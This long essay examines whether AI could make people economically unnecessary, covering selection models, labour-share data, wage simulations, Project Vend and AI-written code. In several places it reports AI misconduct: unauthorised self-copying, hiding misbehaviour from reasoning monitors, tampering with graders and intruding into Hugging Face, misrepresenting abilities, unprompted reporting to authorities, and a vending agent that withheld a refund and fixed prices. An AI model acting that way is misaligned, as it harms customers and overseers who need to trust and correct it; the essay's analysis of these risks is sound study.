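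Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs became far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is a poor comparison, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas an AI agent may be able to send money and rent computers. His argument that a desire for dominance doesn't automatically come with intelligence is stronger. But Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) points out that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites an experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, but thinks defenders could keep them in check much as they do computer viruses.

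Even if Boudry and Friederich are right, domestication mainly protects the people who do the choosing. Flying became safer because the customers were on the plane, but when a company buys AI agents to replace its accounts department, the accountants aren't the customers. In the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted thousands of tenants to make room for sheep. The sheep's docility didn't help the tenants, because the landlords chose what to put on the land. AI agents could therefore displace most people even if they were perfectly obedient.

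### A model of selection by people

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wanted Hendrycks to put his argument into a formal model. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he suggested that the model include people's tendency to copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least early on. He added that most people don't want ruthless assistants any more than ruthless employees. He also suggested including people's ability to write contracts that reward an AI system for doing what they want, as they do with human agents.

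Lo and Zhao have since built a model with something like the first ingredient. In it, AI systems belong to families whose members share software and hardware. Each copy either helps humans, which takes a fraction c of the resources it could have used to multiply, or serves only itself. In each generation, a shock such as a power failure hits a whole family at once with probability p. Humans then restore each helpful copy with probability s and each self-serving one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they can tell the two apart. The family can also partly restore itself, and a is its capacity to do so divided by the humans' capacity.

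If humans offer no other reward and s is above one half, selection favours families in which the share of helpful copies is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative, or one if it is above one. Being helpful works like insurance. It costs something every year but pays off after a disaster. Suppose p is 10 percent, c is 20 percent and s is 90 percent. If the AI systems can't restore themselves at all, selection favours families in which about 39 percent of copies are helpful. If they have a fifth of the humans' capacity to restore them, the figure falls to 16 percent. Above roughly a third, it falls to zero.

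The result supports the idea that institutions treat people better when they need them, but people must also be able to tell helpful AI systems from selfish ones. If they can't, s is one half and selection favours no helpfulness at all, however badly the AI systems need people. Similarly, a worker can protect himself by refusing to work for a cruel employer only if he can tell which employers are cruel.

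The model also partly supports Cowen's optimism. Suppose people reward helpful copies in ordinary years with extra resources, equal to a fraction B of what a copy normally produces for making more copies of itself. Selection then favours complete helpfulness whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. In the example above, B would have to be at least 25 percent. But people must have resources to give, and somebody has to check which systems deserve them. Everyone benefits from this checking, so each person is tempted to leave it to others.

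Deception makes the checking harder. In Kenneth Harris's model, AI systems design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If fooling the human evaluators gets a system more computing power than its ability alone would, evolution selects for both ability and deception. He suggests that objective tests could reduce the risk if people used them instead of their own judgement.

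### What buyers and tests have favoured so far

An objective test can still select for the wrong thing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty AI agents that answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a slightly altered copy of one of the five most profitable agents. Nobody told the agents how the market worked or whether their answers were right.

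One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. The other market charged agents for every token, or small chunk of text, they produced and didn't penalise mistakes. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

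Accuracy drifted upwards in a comparison group where the researchers removed agents at random, so the market caused the collapse, not the process of altering instructions. The collapse took only about fifty replacements per run, and no company has ever spread its habits through an industry that quickly. But real customers would probably stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the experiment is a better guide to markets where buyers can see the price but can't easily check the quality, such as legal or medical advice.

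Pilgrim and colleagues also describe two experiments in which competition favoured worse behaviour. In one from 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win an audience's approval, and the models' harmful behaviour increased. In the other, from 2026, agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. They came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

Evidence from people using chatbots is more encouraging. It suggests that customers may not reward extra flattery, despite a common fear that they will and that AI systems will become steadily more sycophantic as a result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whatever the person was leaning towards. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people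 found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The researchers also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

This supports Cowen's guess that people will choose AI systems that serve them reasonably well. But the participants were choosing advice for themselves, so the experiment can't show what a company would choose if its AI agents increased its profits at somebody else's expense.

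Developers also use tests to select AI systems before customers see them, and the systems can interfere with those tests. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that chose among such agents by their grades might select the ones best at cheating.

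## Whether companies could do without human workers and managers

Companies have always needed people to do the work and to decide what work to do, which has given people two kinds of power over them. Wages let people spend, save and turn down a bad offer. Companies also depend on staff to carry out decisions, so staff can strike, quit, refuse an order or tell outsiders about it. These two kinds of power support each other. A nurse with six months' savings and three other hospitals nearby can complain about unsafe staffing much more freely than a nurse with neither.

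### Refusing and reporting

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. When staff found out, about 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google should not be "in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Few engineers could build such systems and rivals wanted to hire them, so losing them would probably have hurt Google more than losing one contract.

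The staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon got its software anyway because Palantir and other companies took over the work. In 2024 Google fired about fifty employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons. Refusing to do the work is effective while employees are hard to replace, and an AI agent that can write the same code makes them easier to replace.

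Reporting is different because it depends on what a worker knows, not on how hard she is to replace. Erika Cheung spent about six months as a junior employee in the laboratory of Theranos, a blood-testing company, and saw that its machines gave unreliable results. In 2015 she wrote to the federal regulator. Inspectors found a danger to patients, and Theranos later voided two years of results from those machines. Theranos could have replaced Cheung in a week, but she could still have reported what she had seen.

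A company with no staff would have no such witnesses unless its AI agents took on the role, which they might. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model sometimes emailed the authorities or the press when it came across serious wrongdoing and had been told to act boldly. But companies choose their agents, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to choose one that might report it.

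### How much of the income goes to workers

The labour share, the fraction of national income paid to people for work, is a rough gauge of how much companies still need to pay for labour. The main official US measure, which covers businesses outside farming, averaged 64.3 percent from 1947 to 2000, according to a 2011 calculation by economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Popular Information, a politics newsletter, puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 53.7 percent in early 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that it then fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest level on record.

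In the third quarter of 2026, the latest available, the share was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it was 53.8 percent then, so it is now about 53 percent.

A broader measure gives a lower number. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, and notes that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure leaves out self-employed people's earnings and counts the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves as income, so the two figures don't conflict.

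AI does not account for the whole decline. On the figures published at the time, the share had fallen below 58 percent by late 2010, so more than half of the drop since 2000 came before there were useful AI agents. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable firms with few staff. Pay can also rise while the share falls. If the economy doubled in size while the share fell from 64 to 53 percent, total pay would still rise by about two-thirds. The figures show that companies could pay workers a shrinking share of their income for a quarter of a century while none came close to operating without them.

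### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage, which Thompson relied on, is economists' standard reason to doubt that machines could leave people with nothing to do. Suppose an AI agent can check 20 contracts or translate 40 pages in an hour, while a person can check one contract or translate 8 pages. The agent is better at both, but if the person translates 8 pages, the agent saves 12 minutes, in which it can check four more contracts. Somebody therefore gains from giving the person work, however good the agent becomes, provided the agent's time is still worth something.

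The same example shows how small the gain can be. If a firm can rent the agent for $2 an hour, 12 minutes of its time cost 40 cents, so the firm won't pay the person more than 40 cents an hour. In general, the most that a firm will pay for an hour of human work is

w = c × h/a,

where c is the cost of an hour of the agent's work, and h and a are what the person and the agent each produce in an hour. The person should choose the task in which h/a is highest. Someone exactly as productive as the agent can earn at most $2, and someone twice as productive can earn $4. The ceiling disappears only for tasks that the agent can't do at all, where a is zero.

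Comparative advantage therefore implies that some trade will be worthwhile, but not that it will pay for food and rent. Even that trade may not happen, because hiring someone involves paperwork, training and checking, and a firm won't hire if these cost it more than 40 cents an hour. Nor could it legally hire an American at $2 an hour, since the federal minimum wage is $7.25, so in practice a $2 ceiling would mean unemployment.

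Two things could make the outlook better. Agents might remain expensive, because firms have to bid against one another for chips and electricity. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That buys a lot of work, but it is far more than $2 an hour. Prices could also fall, so that $2 bought much more. This is plausible for legal advice or software, but less so for housing, food and heating, because they depend on land and energy that data centres also use.

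### Wages as the last tasks disappear

The ceiling applies to one task at a time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works out what happens to wages across a whole economy as machines take over one task after another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can.

They divide all work into very small tasks, such as reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine would need. Machines master harder tasks every year. Only people can do a task until machines master it, after which a unit of machinery does it exactly as well as a unit of labour. The tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one is a poor substitute for another, just as extra menus don't make up for a restaurant's lack of a cook.

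Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and K the stock of machines relative to the number of workers. With the other values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage is

w = 0.5 (1 − Φ)² / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²)²

until Φ reaches K/(1 + K), and 0.5 from then on. Their economy starts with K at 4.6 and about 61 percent of tasks automated. If nobody built any more machines, wages would change like this:

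| Share of tasks automated | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.76 |
| 40% | 1.15 |
| 60% | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.17 |
| 80% | 0.62 |
| 82% or more | 0.50 |

In the model, automation raises wages at first because machines produce so much of everything else that the remaining human tasks become the scarce part of production. Later, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Once more than 82 percent of tasks are automated, the rest can't occupy everybody, so some people have to do work that machines also do, for what a machine would cost. Because workers in the model are interchangeable, everyone's wage falls to that minimum while almost a fifth of tasks still need people.

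In the full model, owners do build more machines, because automation makes machines more profitable, and this pushes wages back up. Korinek describes the result in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. The paper with Suh simulates four versions of it:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
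| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise along with output, which grows about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last task goes |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large burst, then a long tail of difficult tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

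After the collapse in the baseline case, output grows by 18 percent a year. Companies thrive, and machines could supply, at the same price, any work that strikers withheld.

Korinek and Suh's most important assumption is that there is a hardest human task, which they justify by the brain's finite computing power. If there were always enough harder tasks left, wages could rise forever, and if automation were also moderately fast, the labour share would approach 100 percent, because human work would be the only scarce thing in the economy. They also assume that new jobs only recombine old tasks. For example, writing instructions for chatbots was a new job, but it consisted of reading, writing and judging results. Economists who expect new kinds of work to keep wages up are usually thinking of whole jobs, but a new job doesn't support wages if machines can already do all its tasks.

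That reasoning is persuasive for work that people value for its results, but less so for work they value because a person does it. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. But a society would have to choose to keep these jobs, and a company competing on price would rarely make that choice.

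Other changes to the model raise wages in some cases and lower them in others. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of things in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce after about twenty-five. But if AI also speeds up research, productivity rises across the economy, and wages could rise even for people who are paid only what it would cost to use a machine instead. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's work loses its value.

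### An AI behind the counter

Experiments can test whether companies are close to doing without human workers and managers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and included the warning, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it chose the stock and prices while people from Andon Labs handled the goods.

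Claudius did badly, and Anthropic concluded, "we would not hire Claudius". It was good at finding suppliers for odd requests, including Dutch specialities, but it gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and sold tungsten cubes at a loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software to keep track of customers, and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that the agent still made legal mistakes and that customers could still manipulate it. At one point it was ready to agree a price for onions months in advance, without accounting for a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures.

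Within a year, an AI agent went from losing money to making it in a job that consists mostly of small commercial decisions. The conditions were easy, since the customers were Anthropic's own employees, the shop had no serious competitor, and people still filled the machines. The trial is decent evidence about small-scale judgement but provides no evidence about physical work.

Andon Labs also built a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which removes the physical work and lets researchers repeat the test. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and orders stock and sets prices over months of simulated time. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But the results varied widely from run to run. In one, the agent acted as if it had closed the business and tried to report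 the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

By February 2026 a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year in a harder version of the test. It also promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and in a version with competing machines it organised an agreement to keep prices high. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. A human shop assistant with the same instructions might have sent the refund anyway, out of the sort of unwritten scruple that Scott Alexander expected automation to remove. Losing such scruples could matter before job losses do, because a company needs to replace only the few people who would have objected.

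A real company may soon provide a harder test. Skyfall AI, a startup, announced in July 2026 that it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that people will only sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file taxes. Skyfall aims to double the company's revenue within six months and to publish its failures and successes. The six months would end in January 2027 at the earliest. Revenue is a poor target, since an AI could double it by selling below cost, which is roughly what Claudius did with the tungsten cubes.

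Some founders already run companies with hardly any staff. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes ChatPRD, a service for product managers with more than 100,000 users. Its founder, Claire Vo, is the only full-time human employee, and nine AI agents answer sales enquiries, manage her calendar and do other office work. The article also cites the payments company Stripe, which counted more than twice as many one-person businesses earning over $1 million in 2025 as in 2023, though Stripe doesn't attribute all of the increase to AI.

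In *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale*, Teo (2026) cites research on more than 2,900 startups, which found that those built around AI from the beginning tend to have fewer employees and fewer layers of management. Although Teo runs such a company, he cautions that this doesn't prove small teams are more productive. Young software companies have always been small, and founders who expect to need few people may be the ones who build around AI. A company can now put off hiring its first manager for much longer, but it still needs its founder to decide what the agents are for.

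### Who writes the code

AI companies have gone furthest in handing skilled work to AI, and they have published figures on it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from the filing that Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code.

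The company's earlier claims of this kind needed some correction. In autumn 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 percent of the code for most of its teams. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI had written more like 50 percent of the code that engineers merged into the company's products. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this share was over 80 percent by May 2026, up from the low single digits in February 2025. The share has therefore risen steeply, even if any one of these figures is unreliable.

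The volume of code has also grown, but it is a weaker measure of how much more the company gets done. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The Decoder reports that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by about four, and the company thinks the true figure is a bit lower.

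Despite this, companies still employ human workers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei as saying that a company whose AI writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many engineers, who spend their time on the hardest parts and on supervising the AI. The middle rows of the wage table show the same effect. When machines do nine-tenths of a job, the last tenth limits how much gets done, so people who can do it become more valuable. By the same logic, engineers could be very well paid shortly before companies stop needing them.

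Google still needs human engineers, even though AI generates most of its new code. In April 2026 the company said that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, but engineers still had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute to them, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

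Anthropic's 90 percent and Google DeepMind's 88 percent could both be true of the same company, because the first is the share of lines that AI wrote and the second is the share of changes that needed human intervention. An editor who sends an article back twice with comments hasn't written any of it, but the newspaper couldn't have printed it without her. Google DeepMind's figure is a much better measure of dependence on labour, and it implies that about one change in eight needed no human intervention.

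OpenAI's tests had similar results. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents finish 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and pass 79 percent of checks on training runs. But they fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). OpenAI says humans are still central to developing AI.

The companies also have a strong motive to change this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI starts to build better AI. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called such self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The laboratory had reported no significant speed-up in October, so the effect is either new or hard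 to measure. Both companies are describing the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues predicted.

### Which dependence is going first

The need for humans is falling fastest in routine office work. AI agents already write most of the code at two leading companies and answer the sales emails at ChatPRD, and a founder can often rent agents for such work instead of hiring people. The need for human judgement is also falling, sooner than many people expected. The AI agent Claudius learned to turn a profit in under a year. But nobody has yet shown an AI agent making good decisions for a large company over a long period, and the share of changes that agents make unaided, one in eight, is still low.

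Automation of physical work is further behind. People carried the stock in Project Vend, and neither Skyfall's nor ChatPRD's business involves physical work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots as its most capable, with better dexterity and reliability. This is the developer's description of its own product, and figures from warehouses or building sites would be needed to show that robots were replacing many people there. A software company could stop needing human labour years before a roofing company does.

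Accountability will probably be the longest-lasting reason to keep humans, because it doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Google's engineers have to approve code, Skyfall's staff have to sign the tax return, and many countries require companies to have human directors. Customers also want somebody to blame. At Anthropic, Claude has taken over the typing, but people still hold the authority. According to its filing, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder decisions.

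But a human can stay accountable without having much control. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies human review as the next bottleneck in producing software. Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day reviewing ten changes, or 12 minutes on each. If her colleagues' agents produce eight times as many, she has 90 seconds for each, and before long she will approve most of them without reading them closely. Her company can then truthfully report that a person approved every change. Accountability also requires very few people. If one director can sign for a thousand agents, the law keeps only one human in the company, and only that person has any bargaining power.

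Several things would show that a company no longer depended on labour. The share of changes that need no human would approach 100 percent without a rise in failures. Pay for a given kind of work would fall towards the cost of having AI do it. Reviewers could be away for a month without anyone finding more mistakes than usual when they returned.

A strike is the clearest test, because it removes the workers and leaves everything else in place. In August 1983 about 675,000 employees of the American telephone company AT&T walked out. Forty years earlier this would have stopped phone calls across much of the country, but by 1983 machines connected most calls, and managers filled in for the operators who handled the rest. Callers who dialled direct hardly noticed. Although the strikers could no longer stop most calls, they still won a better pay offer after three weeks, probably because the company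 couldn't put off installing and repairing telephones forever. An AI-run company that could also install, repair and plan without people would have no reason to settle with strikers.

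## Whether an economy could do without human customers and owners

In the 1950s Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, toured a newly automated Ford engine plant. A company official asked him how he would collect union dues from all those machines. Reuther liked to say he had wondered how Ford would sell them cars. People still respond in much the same way to the idea that AI could run an economy without human workers. They argue that companies need customers, and that people without wages can't buy much.

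Consumers buy most of what the American economy produces. In the third quarter of 2026, they spent at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, was $33.0 trillion at an annual rate, according to *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), a summary from the Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee. Consumer spending was therefore 67.6 percent of GDP.

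But no single company can do much about the shared need for customers. Suppose a company pays its workers $1 billion a year, and they spend 1 percent of that on its products. If it replaces them all with machines, it saves $1 billion in wages and loses $10 million in sales. Other companies lose the remaining $990 million of spending. Each company could therefore have good reason to automate even if together they ended up short of customers.

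Customers can also be governments, or companies buying machines, buildings and software. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) shows consumer spending falling from 62.7 percent of GDP in 1941 to about 53 percent in 1942, when the government was buying ships and tanks for the war. Factories still had plenty of work. The consumer share had risen from 74 percent in 1929 to 81.8 percent in 1932 because investment collapsed in the Depression. A high consumer share evidently doesn't mean that companies have plenty of customers.

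However, companies normally invest because they expect to sell something to a person in the end. A carmaker buys robots because people buy cars. It is less obvious that investment could continue without human consumers.

### Steel and robots

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay about the battery company also describes a much simpler economy with no consumers. One company turns steel into mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment.

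Suppose 100 tonnes of steel make 10 robots, and 10 robots mine 120 tonnes before they wear out. That is enough steel for 12 robots, which mine 144 tonnes, and so on. After n rounds, the steel produced in each round is

100 × 1.2^n tonnes.

| Round | Steel produced |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 tonnes |
| 10 | 619 tonnes |
| 20 | 3,834 tonnes |
| 50 | 910,000 tonnes |
| 92 | 1.9 billion tonnes |

By round 92, the two companies would produce about as much steel per round as the world now makes in a year, and no human would buy any of it.

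These numbers are made up, and they leave out the electricity, land and spare parts that robots also need, among other things. If suppliers of those things took 15 of every 120 tonnes as payment, growth would fall from 20 percent a round to 5 percent. If they took 20 tonnes, growth would stop, and if they took more, the loop would shrink. Poorer ore would have the same effect. A real loop would therefore have to include power stations, chip factories and many other businesses, and Alexander wrote that he was nowhere near knowing whether a whole economy could form such a loop.

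The existing economy contains many of the same links, though, since steelworks already supply the makers of mining equipment, but people take wages, profits and taxes out of it. They could do the same here by removing 20 tonnes every round, and the two companies would carry on forever at the same size. The machines would work equally well whether or not anyone removed the 20 tonnes, so what happens to them depends on who owns the companies.

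### Who would pay for it

Alexander argued that nobody would set up a loop of companies that sold only to one another, except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people. Later companies could sell to the first ones, and so on, but each still depended on a person buying something at the end of the chain. A very rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but it is hard to see why she would want to.

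He did find one accidental loop. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price a book about fly genetics. One program kept its price just below the other's, while the other kept its price about 27 percent above the first's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27 percent, and one passed $23 million before anybody noticed and corrected it. Nobody had bought a copy, so the loop had used hardly any resources. A loop of real companies would have bills to pay, and would soon run out of money if it made a loss. An accidental loop that made money would be more worrying, because it would look like a success.

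Alexander also worried about long chains of companies in which each one slightly misunderstands what the next one wants. If every company got its customer's wishes 99 percent right, a chain of a hundred would preserve only about 37 percent of what the person at the end wanted. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because customers can refuse to pay for the wrong thing. Errors would build up mainly where buyers couldn't judge what they were getting.

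He asked why anyone would finance a loop on purpose, and there is a better answer than he allowed. Even an investor with no use for steel would do well to own a business that grows 20 percent a round, if she can later sell her shares or demand a payout. Berkshire Hathaway paid a single dividend in the sixty years that Warren Buffett ran it, and its shareholders were mostly happy because their shares kept rising. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a large buyer of its chips. Both companies hoped that people and businesses would eventually pay for OpenAI's products, but under the plan the money would first circulate between the two companies.

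People would therefore finance loops deliberately, and this need not harm anyone while people can still take the money out.

### Shareholders of last resort

Alexander thought humans "should always be the stockholders of last resort". He reasoned that people have to put up the money for the first company, so even if it invests in a second company, which invests in a third, the chain of ownership still begins with people. He wasn't certain, and added "is this right?" in brackets.

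The arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose two companies each own 90 percent of the other, and people own the remaining 10 percent of each. When one company pays out a dollar, people receive 10 cents and the other company receives 90. If the other company then pays out its 90 cents, people receive 9 cents, then 8.1 cents from the next payment, and so on. The payments to people add up to the whole dollar. The argument fails only if the companies stop paying out or people no longer own any shares.

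At present most chains do lead to people. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) gives the following holders of corporate shares at the end of 2025:

| Holder | Value (trillions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| "Household sector" | $47.2 | 42% |
| Foreign residents | $20.5 | 18% |
| Mutual funds | $17.1 | 15% |
| Exchange-traded funds | $10.8 | 10% |
| Pension funds | $9.9 | 9% |
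| Non-financial companies | $3.7 | 3% |
| Others | $2.3 | 2% |

The $111.4 trillion total includes foreign shares that Americans own, and it counts some wealth twice because exchange-traded funds hold shares and also issue their own.

Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024), in *Who's Left to Tax?*, looked behind the funds to find the beneficial owners of American companies at the end of 2022. Foreigners owned 42 percent, Americans' retirement accounts 27 percent and their taxable accounts 27 percent. The foreign share is much higher than in the table partly because it includes the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Rosenthal and Mucciolo also point out that the Federal Reserve's household sector is a leftover category that includes shares owned by nonprofit organisations.

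Those nonprofits are an exception to Alexander's claim, because they own corporate stock but have no human shareholders themselves. Harvard's endowment was worth about $40 billion in 2020, and no person can demand a share of it. Shaviro (2020), a tax scholar summarising an earlier study, puts nonprofits' share of American corporate stock at about 5 percent.

Human ownership is also very unequal. The poorest half of American households held 1.1 percent of household-owned shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40 percent held 11.6 percent, down from 21.2 percent in mid-2002, and the richest tenth held about 87 percent. Companies have little reason to serve most of the population if they serve people only because people own them.

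### Living on capital

Still, people could remain customers after wages had gone. As Tom Davidson argued, they could live on their capital instead. They would spend some of the profits on food, medicine and holidays, and companies would compete to provide these much as they do now.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explored such a world in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich bought more hammers, each one earned less, and the workers who could use them became more valuable. But robots that can do everything people can do would not need workers, so they would stay useful as they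 multiplied, and their owners' share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

Income would then be distributed roughly as capital is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They suggest that income inequality might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and keep rising if the rich did better. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

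Owning a home wouldn't help much, because a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to the production of computers or robots. Yet real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Shares would be more useful, but 42 percent of Americans had none in 2022.

Even if all the spending in such an economy came from humans, little of it might go toward what most people need. One person with an income of $1 billion has as much to spend as 20,000 people with $50,000 each, but she won't buy as many groceries as they would. She might buy a yacht or shares in a robot factory instead.

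Other people would need a claim on the profits. Households and nonprofits held $64.8 trillion of shares, directly and through funds, in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Households and Nonprofit Organizations; Directly and Indirectly Held Corporate Equities* (2026). An income of 4 percent from those shares would be $2.6 trillion a year, less than an eighth of current consumer spending. Full automation would make profits far larger, so there would be enough money to support everyone. Trammell and Patel think sharing it would be easier than redistribution is today because governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging people from working. But it would also be harder because robot factories could go anywhere, including places with low taxes and no skilled workers. They therefore want countries to agree on a progressive tax on capital.

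Economists disagree about whether the labour share would fall to zero. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether all income goes to capital, so in their model automation alone doesn't guarantee it. Where it does happen, they favour a tax-funded basic income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, identifies several assumptions behind the forecast, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, makes the broader complaint that people making economic arguments about AI often rely on assumptions they haven't stated or even noticed.

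One such assumption is that the owners will be human. A member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team commented on Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems would probably end up with the capital and that the human share would go "to roughly 0". The commenter argued that rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and that AI systems will identify the valuable ones before people do. People can't protect themselves by buying a bit of everything, because many of the best assets won't be for sale to the public. Trammell and Patel's figures support that last point, since they show that the fraction of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

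AI systems can't own shares at present, so the comment leaves out how they would become owners. But people's share of ownership could shrink if any other owner, AI or not, earns more or spends less than they do.

### How a small saver overtakes everyone else

Alexander imagined a philanthropist setting up an automated charity that supports mathematical research and holds 0.1 percent of the world's money. He thought this would do little harm, because the other 99.9 percent would still reflect what humans wanted. But he assumed that the charity's share would stay small.

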